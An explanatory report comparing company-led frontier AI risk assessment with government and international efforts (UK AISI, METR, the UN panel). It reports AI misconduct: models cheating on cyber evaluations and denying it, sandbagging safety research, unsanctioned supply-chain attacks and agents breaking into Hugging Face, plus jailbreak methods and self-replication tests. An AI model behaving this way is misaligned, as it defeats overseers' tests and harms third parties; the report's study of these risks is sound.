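# International Assessment of Frontier AI Risk Compared with Company-Led Safety Efforts

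## What frontier AI risk assessment is and who carries it out

Frontier AI risk assessment means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, judging what harm could follow, and comparing that harm with what people are prepared to accept. Governments and companies have both done this since 2023. In November 2023, governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and commissioned an international scientific report there. Britain opened a public institute to test models, other countries followed, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The companies that build the systems began to assess the dangers under policies they wrote themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an AI risk non-profit, dated the first of these policies to September 2023 and counted twelve by the end of 2025.

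### The basic terms

The companies that made safety promises to governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose AI (models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that governments commissioned at Bletchley (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly the same sense. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a broader definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It also includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, groups of AI agents that work together, and robots that run on such models, so a leading model for protein design could meet its definition but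 not the one from Seoul. The conference's writing group declined to set any threshold of model size or computing power. Under all three definitions the boundary moves as models improve, so assessors have to repeat their work on each new generation.

In what follows, an evaluation is always a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. It may be a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score), red-teaming (a search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model) or an uplift study (a comparison of how well people perform a task with and without the model). An evaluation is only one input to a risk assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations beside several other parts of risk assessment, including the safety of the whole system and the analysis of effects further downstream. The word can mislead readers from older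 fields of risk management, where "evaluation" is a later stage in which a risk that has already been analysed is compared with a standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) keeps that order, with planning, identification and analysis before evaluation, and mitigation after it.

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A threshold is a level of capability or risk that triggers a stated safeguard or decision. OpenAI, for example, has committed not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risk. Most company thresholds, like this one, describe what a model can do without stating how likely a disaster would have to be for the company to hold back. Bengio and colleagues note that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power, by contrast,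 work with explicit numerical limits.

### From a test score to a release decision

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software and breaking into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

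The institute's staff began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The testers then ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimate would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*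 that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

These figures all measure capability. To estimate harm, an assessor also has to consider who could obtain the model, which networks they would attack and how well defended those networks are. AISI's simulations had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. No such test can measure how many networks are weak, how many attackers would make the effort, or how much defenders would gain from using the same model to find and repair their own flaws, so two competent assessors could accept the 73% figure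 and still disagree about the danger. Some companies also count only the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, and this can lower the estimate considerably.

Poor scores need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is small.

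The last step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos Preview. It limited the model to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder, a news site. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the model but did not change its capability. AISI addressed its published advice to organisations that run computer networks (install security updates, control access, keep logs) and did not say whether Anthropic should release the model. This division of labour is normal. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide about release, but as of February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

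### Who judges, and what obliges anyone to take part

Frontier AI risk assessments differ in who makes the judgement and in what obliges anyone to take part. The assessor may be the developer, a third-party evaluator (an organisation that is neither the developer nor a government), a single government, or a body that many governments set up together. The obligation may come from a law, a contract or a public promise, or there may be none. These are separate questions, so a voluntary assessment need not be company-run, and a government-backed one need not be compulsory. Five arrangements now in use combine the answers in different ways.

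A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. The developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what follows, so the card reports a self-assessment. Developers first published system cards by custom, and the companies at Seoul then promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations. The law has since begun to regulate how developers assess risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, although each developer still writes its own framework.

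In a METR review, an outside organisation judges the risk under terms set by contract. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could redact their own confidential information. They had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left the project silently before agreeing to the use of its confidential information.

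A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reflects the judgement of one government. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has priority access to leading models through cooperation with developers, for instance under a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but has no statutory power to demand access.

In the Seoul commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments, the sixteen original signatories promised to assess their own models. Each company is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and check whether its models have crossed them. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate".

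Many governments together created the UN Scientific Panel. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and limits their work to non-military AI. It gives them no power to test models or demand anything from developers, and companies have no obligation to deal with them.

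Governments back the AISI test, the Seoul commitments and the UN Panel, but none of these requires a company to give anyone access to a model. METR and AISI need the consent of the companies they examine, though both reach their own conclusions. The clearest legal duty in the group is for developers to assess themselves, so a law can require an assessment without making it independent.

The source of the obligation determines whether an assessor sees a model and on what terms, because a company that is free to refuse can bargain. The judge picks the tests and decides how worrying a score is. A second judge made a difference in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's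 early warning threshold.

### Testing a model and synthesising evidence

AISI and the UN Panel differ in their methods as well as in the number of governments behind them. AISI ran a particular model on its own equipment and produced new measurements. The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report, which the General Assembly requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter briefs. The *International AI Safety Report* is also a synthesis. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

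Most intergovernmental work on frontier AI risk is synthesis of this kind or cooperation between national bodies that do their own testing. These bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Intergovernmental work takes these forms partly because few countries have much capacity to test. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government without its own testers has to rely on published syntheses or on results that a partner chooses to share.

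| Assessor | Access to models | Output | Usual speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including unreleased models | System card | At or around release | Can restrict, delay or cancel a release |
| Third-party evaluator (METR) | By contract; can include internal models and records | Review or public report, subject to redaction | About three months | Publication only |
| One government (UK AISI) | By agreement with the developer | Test results and advice to government | Weeks | Can advise and publish; cannot block a release |
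| Body of many governments (UN Scientific Panel) | None under its mandate | Synthesis of existing research | Once a year, plus briefs | None; reports to governments |

Unlike a single test, a synthesis can compare dozens of studies, identify where their results conflict, and point out questions that nobody has studied. On their own, AISI's figures for Mythos Preview do not show how well simulated attacks predict real ones.

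International assessments lag behind new models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Mythos Preview appeared two months later and, in some attempts, completed a cyberattack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first concerns reliable performance on programming and the second occasional success at hacking. Still, anyone who relied only on the February report in summer 2026 would have had an outdated picture of what the leading models could do.

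Synthesis also depends on what others have made public. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still use that evidence in reaching its conclusions, but an international panel that works from published research would have only the conclusions unless Anthropic shared more.

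## How companies assess their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each assess their models under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in December 2025, when METR compared twelve such policies. The three policies differ in detail but follow much the same sequence. The company picks the dangers, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, adds safeguards where a model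 reaches a threshold, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes an account.

### Dangers and thresholds

All three companies test whether a model can help people make biological or chemical weapons and whether it can speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also track skill at cyberattacks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation of people and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. Its current table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the version in force in December 2025 covered.

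To set a threshold, a company describes a specific way a model's abilities could lead to severe harm (a "threat model") and works out which abilities the model would need. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. Anthropic's lower threshold is similar to OpenAI's. A model reaches Anthropic's upper threshold if it could stand in for the specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a world-leading group of perhaps a few hundred people.

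These definitions depend on a baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. An old baseline is more cautious, because comparing each new model with last year's would make every advance look small, even if the total change were large.

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In the second case, the new rate must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without such help.

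Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input need not produce twice the rate of progress.

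### Tests and safeguards

Companies typically test their models during training, before release and afterwards. The tests during training matter most for OpenAI's Critical level, because a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The judgement was precautionary. OpenAI's tests and expert advice no longer excluded the capability, but OpenAI had not shown that Astra had it.

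A test has to draw out a model's full capabilities. The public version of a model may refuse a dangerous request but comply once a user finds a way around the refusal, so testers who treat the refusal as inability will underestimate the danger. METR found commitments to draw out full capabilities in seven of the twelve policies.

Safeguards are mainly meant to stop users from getting dangerous help and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To guard against biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and security controls on the weights.

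A safeguard that works in tests can still be missing in practice, and testing the model's abilities would not reveal the gap. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

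### Who decides, and what the company publishes

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people inside the company make the final safety decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the case for safety before general release.

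Anthropic publishes system cards for individual models and now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models together, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may redact trade secrets and information that could help attackers, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

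In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also revealed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the model as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A company that published only system cards at release would have had no reason to mention it.

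### What the companies loosened and tightened

OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, choosing to address that risk through its terms of service and monitoring. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own framework.

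The same revision tightened OpenAI's policy in one respect, by prominently addressing misaligned models in use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomed this change. The critique's main complaint was that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

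Anthropic made the larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated the old promises into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. For example, at the automated-research threshold, the policy recommends that the industry have strong protection against theft by the best-resourced attackers, while Anthropic's own plan promises ambitious security research.

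The same version introduced Risk Reports, a published roadmap of safety goals and a procedure for outside review. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports and roadmap make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what it chooses to report about itself. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, most recently in July.

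### What only the developer can see

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a model's high benchmark score reflects skill or memorized answers. The developer can check by searching the training data for the answers. It can also compare snapshots of a model taken during training, read records of how its staff use the model, and test models that nobody outside the company knows about.

Including unreleased models can change an assessment of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. He finds that this account no longer fits when the internal models are added to the chart, and that progress appears to have sped up.

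Daily use inside the company can also reveal a model's faults. For example, if a model did worse work on safety research than on other research without disclosing it, staff who used it for both might notice. They could then write pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, compare the results, and run the same pairs on snapshots from training to find out when the difference first appeared.

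The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Heavy internal use of AI can also weaken self-assessment. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside a developer may have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. At the automated-research threshold, where such systems might do much of the risk analysis themselves, Anthropic recommends that developers consider carefully whether such manipulation has happened.

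### METR's review of Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material and published its findings in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary. METR agreed for other reasons, including results from its own tests, and advised Anthropic to report measures that would reveal a change earlier.

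METR then got much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

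METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. The estimates also range well above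 and below 2, so the benchmark data alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly 2.

Other evidence might have narrowed the range, but Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, because publication could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers cannot separate the two motives. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access for criticising a company's redactions.

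METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It therefore judged that the public report understated the speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was literally accurate, but it obscured how close the estimate was to Anthropic's own threshold.

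The disagreement was fairly narrow. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, the last date the report covered. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had been crossed, based on her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy.

METR published on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy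 counts both expected and observed acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so the decision was even harder for outsiders to check than METR's estimate.

It is also unclear how much outside review the decision will lead to. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. If only future models cross the threshold, the rule might not apply to the next report. In its separate plan for the threshold, Anthropic does promise a review by at least one outside party.

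### The case for self-assessment, and its weak point

Developers know the most about their models, can act fastest and never lose access to them. OpenAI went from a test result on Astra to a public warning within days, while METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at one company, and worked from records that Anthropic had made. Dangers can also arise before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Only someone with daily access can watch for such incidents. Companies also publish bad news, such as Anthropic's disclosure about its classifiers and OpenAI's warning about Astra. These disclosures are evidence of some candour, though readers cannot tell from them what the companies withheld.

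The structural weakness is that a company can revise a threshold, or the consequences of reaching it, as its models get close. All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for revision. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise about safeguards in February 2026 and declared its research threshold met in November. By then, meeting the threshold called for more logging of AI development, more security research and more reporting, but did not by itself require a pause. The order of events does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid a pause. In November, Anthropic also used its discretion cautiously by declaring the threshold met before it believed any current model had crossed it.

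Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If OpenAI used its own clause about rivals, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

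GovAI accepts part of this defence because it considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company will not keep. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, which gives each a reason to loosen its policy before any of them has been undercut. The checks on such changes are mostly internal. Anthropic's board must approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish what it changed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its judgements about risk were right.

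## How governments test models, alone and jointly

The British and American institutes test frontier models with their own staff and questions, in some cases before release. This gives their governments evidence that does not come from the developer's tests. The institutes have also run joint tests with other members of their international network, mainly to find out why competent teams can get different scores from the same model.

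### Access and time

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. According to the institute's review of 2025, the British government's memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere also include commitments to work with it. Microsoft began a similar collaboration in May 2026. Developers can still decline, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that both companies would.

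*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI in October 2024, lists what its testers need from a developer. They want the version of the model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. Regular talks with the company's own evaluators help them calibrate their results. They also want a guarantee that the company will not log their tests, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions.

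Government testers often have little time with a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. According to this list, UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. CAISI had one week with each. Many developers disclose no duration, so these cases may not be typical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

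Testing of Opus 4.5 began on 13 November, and Anthropic released the model on the 24th, which left the company only three or four days to consider the finished results.

To cope with short testing windows, UK AISI staff write and review the tests, the scoring rules and a draft report before they receive a model. The draft includes the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. The institute compares this to preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before they see the data. Preparing this way saves time and makes it harder to adjust a test afterwards to fit a result.

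### The kinds of test

In 2024 the institute planned three tiers of testing. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, the testers spend another one to two weeks on standard testing, in which they tailor prompts to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some outside expertise. Elevated testing can take several weeks and include full expert red-teaming and studies with human volunteers.

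Three working days would therefore have allowed little more than light testing, unless the institute has become much faster since 2024. The plan also relies on light tests to reveal problems, but the institute acknowledged that it did not know how often they would miss a danger that more intensive tests would find.

**Cyber.** The testers use hacking challenges and simulated networks, the same ones they later used to test Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Apprentice-level means roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience.

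**Biology and chemistry.** In automated tests, the model answers open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers using criteria written by experts. Testers check these grades against those of human experts. In human uplift studies, the comparison group uses existing tools such as internet search. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unsafe, so researchers need harmless tasks that require similar skills, and they must show that these tasks are good substitutes. The institute also studies safeguards, and in October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training could undo the protection.

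**Autonomy.** One concern is that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. UK AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the separate skills a model would need to do this. In the third quarter of 2025, the institute found that the five best-performing models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of installing a copy and keeping access to it. It observed progress only in controlled, simplified settings, and even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to.

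**Safeguards.** The testers try to get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. In February 2026 they introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks (ways round a model's protections that work for many different requests) against the best-defended systems. These tests measure how well a model's protections hold, so a model can do badly on them without being especially skilled at anything dangerous.

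The institute also looks at what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services the target depends on.

Models can also distort their own results. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A model that gets the answer by an unintended shortcut gets the same score as one that solves the problem, so testers who look only at the final score may credit it with a skill it has not shown. They have to read the record of what the model did, which takes longer than a three-day window allows.

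### What the developer and the public learn

The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before a model's release, so that the company can fix weaknesses such as a way round a safeguard. The institute does not certify models as safe, and in 2024 it considered the science too immature for anyone to do so. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) added that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

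UK AISI says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, such as ways to misuse a model. Its staff work in groups with access only to the information they need, and they use code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. Some findings appear later on the institute's website and some in the developer's system card. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the institute has found a serious problem, or how often a company has fixed one.

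The secrecy protects the trade secrets and methods of attack that testers handle. Their work can also cause harm. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident that it disclosed in August 2026. It was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

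Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Developers of closed-weight models keep them on servers they control, where they can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw a model. They permanently lose those options once they publish the weights. Defenders therefore have until open models match today's closed ones to prepare.

UK AISI published its first estimate of that delay in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short cyber tasks. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and 8 suited experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. The testers also ran models ten times on "The Last Ones", the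 32-step simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. They then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 |
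| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

From these comparisons, the institute estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper to run at advertised prices, which matters if an attacker wants to make many attempts.

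The estimate has several weak points. The institute has only a few simulated networks, so it treats those results as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. Most importantly, the lag of 4 to 7 months is measured against closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps the institute had recorded, so open models may take longer than 7 months to match Mythos Preview.

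Within days, the British and American institutes tested the next leading open-weight contender, Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. On 23 July the institutes published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The testers used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.

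Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

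Kimi K3, which comes from an open-weight developer, also finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, had done so more often about three months earlier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the scores do not show what an ordinary user could get from those models. The way the company hosted Kimi K3 also limited which tests could be run, so the estimate of its overall cyber skill is less certain.

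### The American route

In April 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share access and findings. Later that year the US institute signed its first agreements to test companies' models, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December 2024.

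In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models, though many had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

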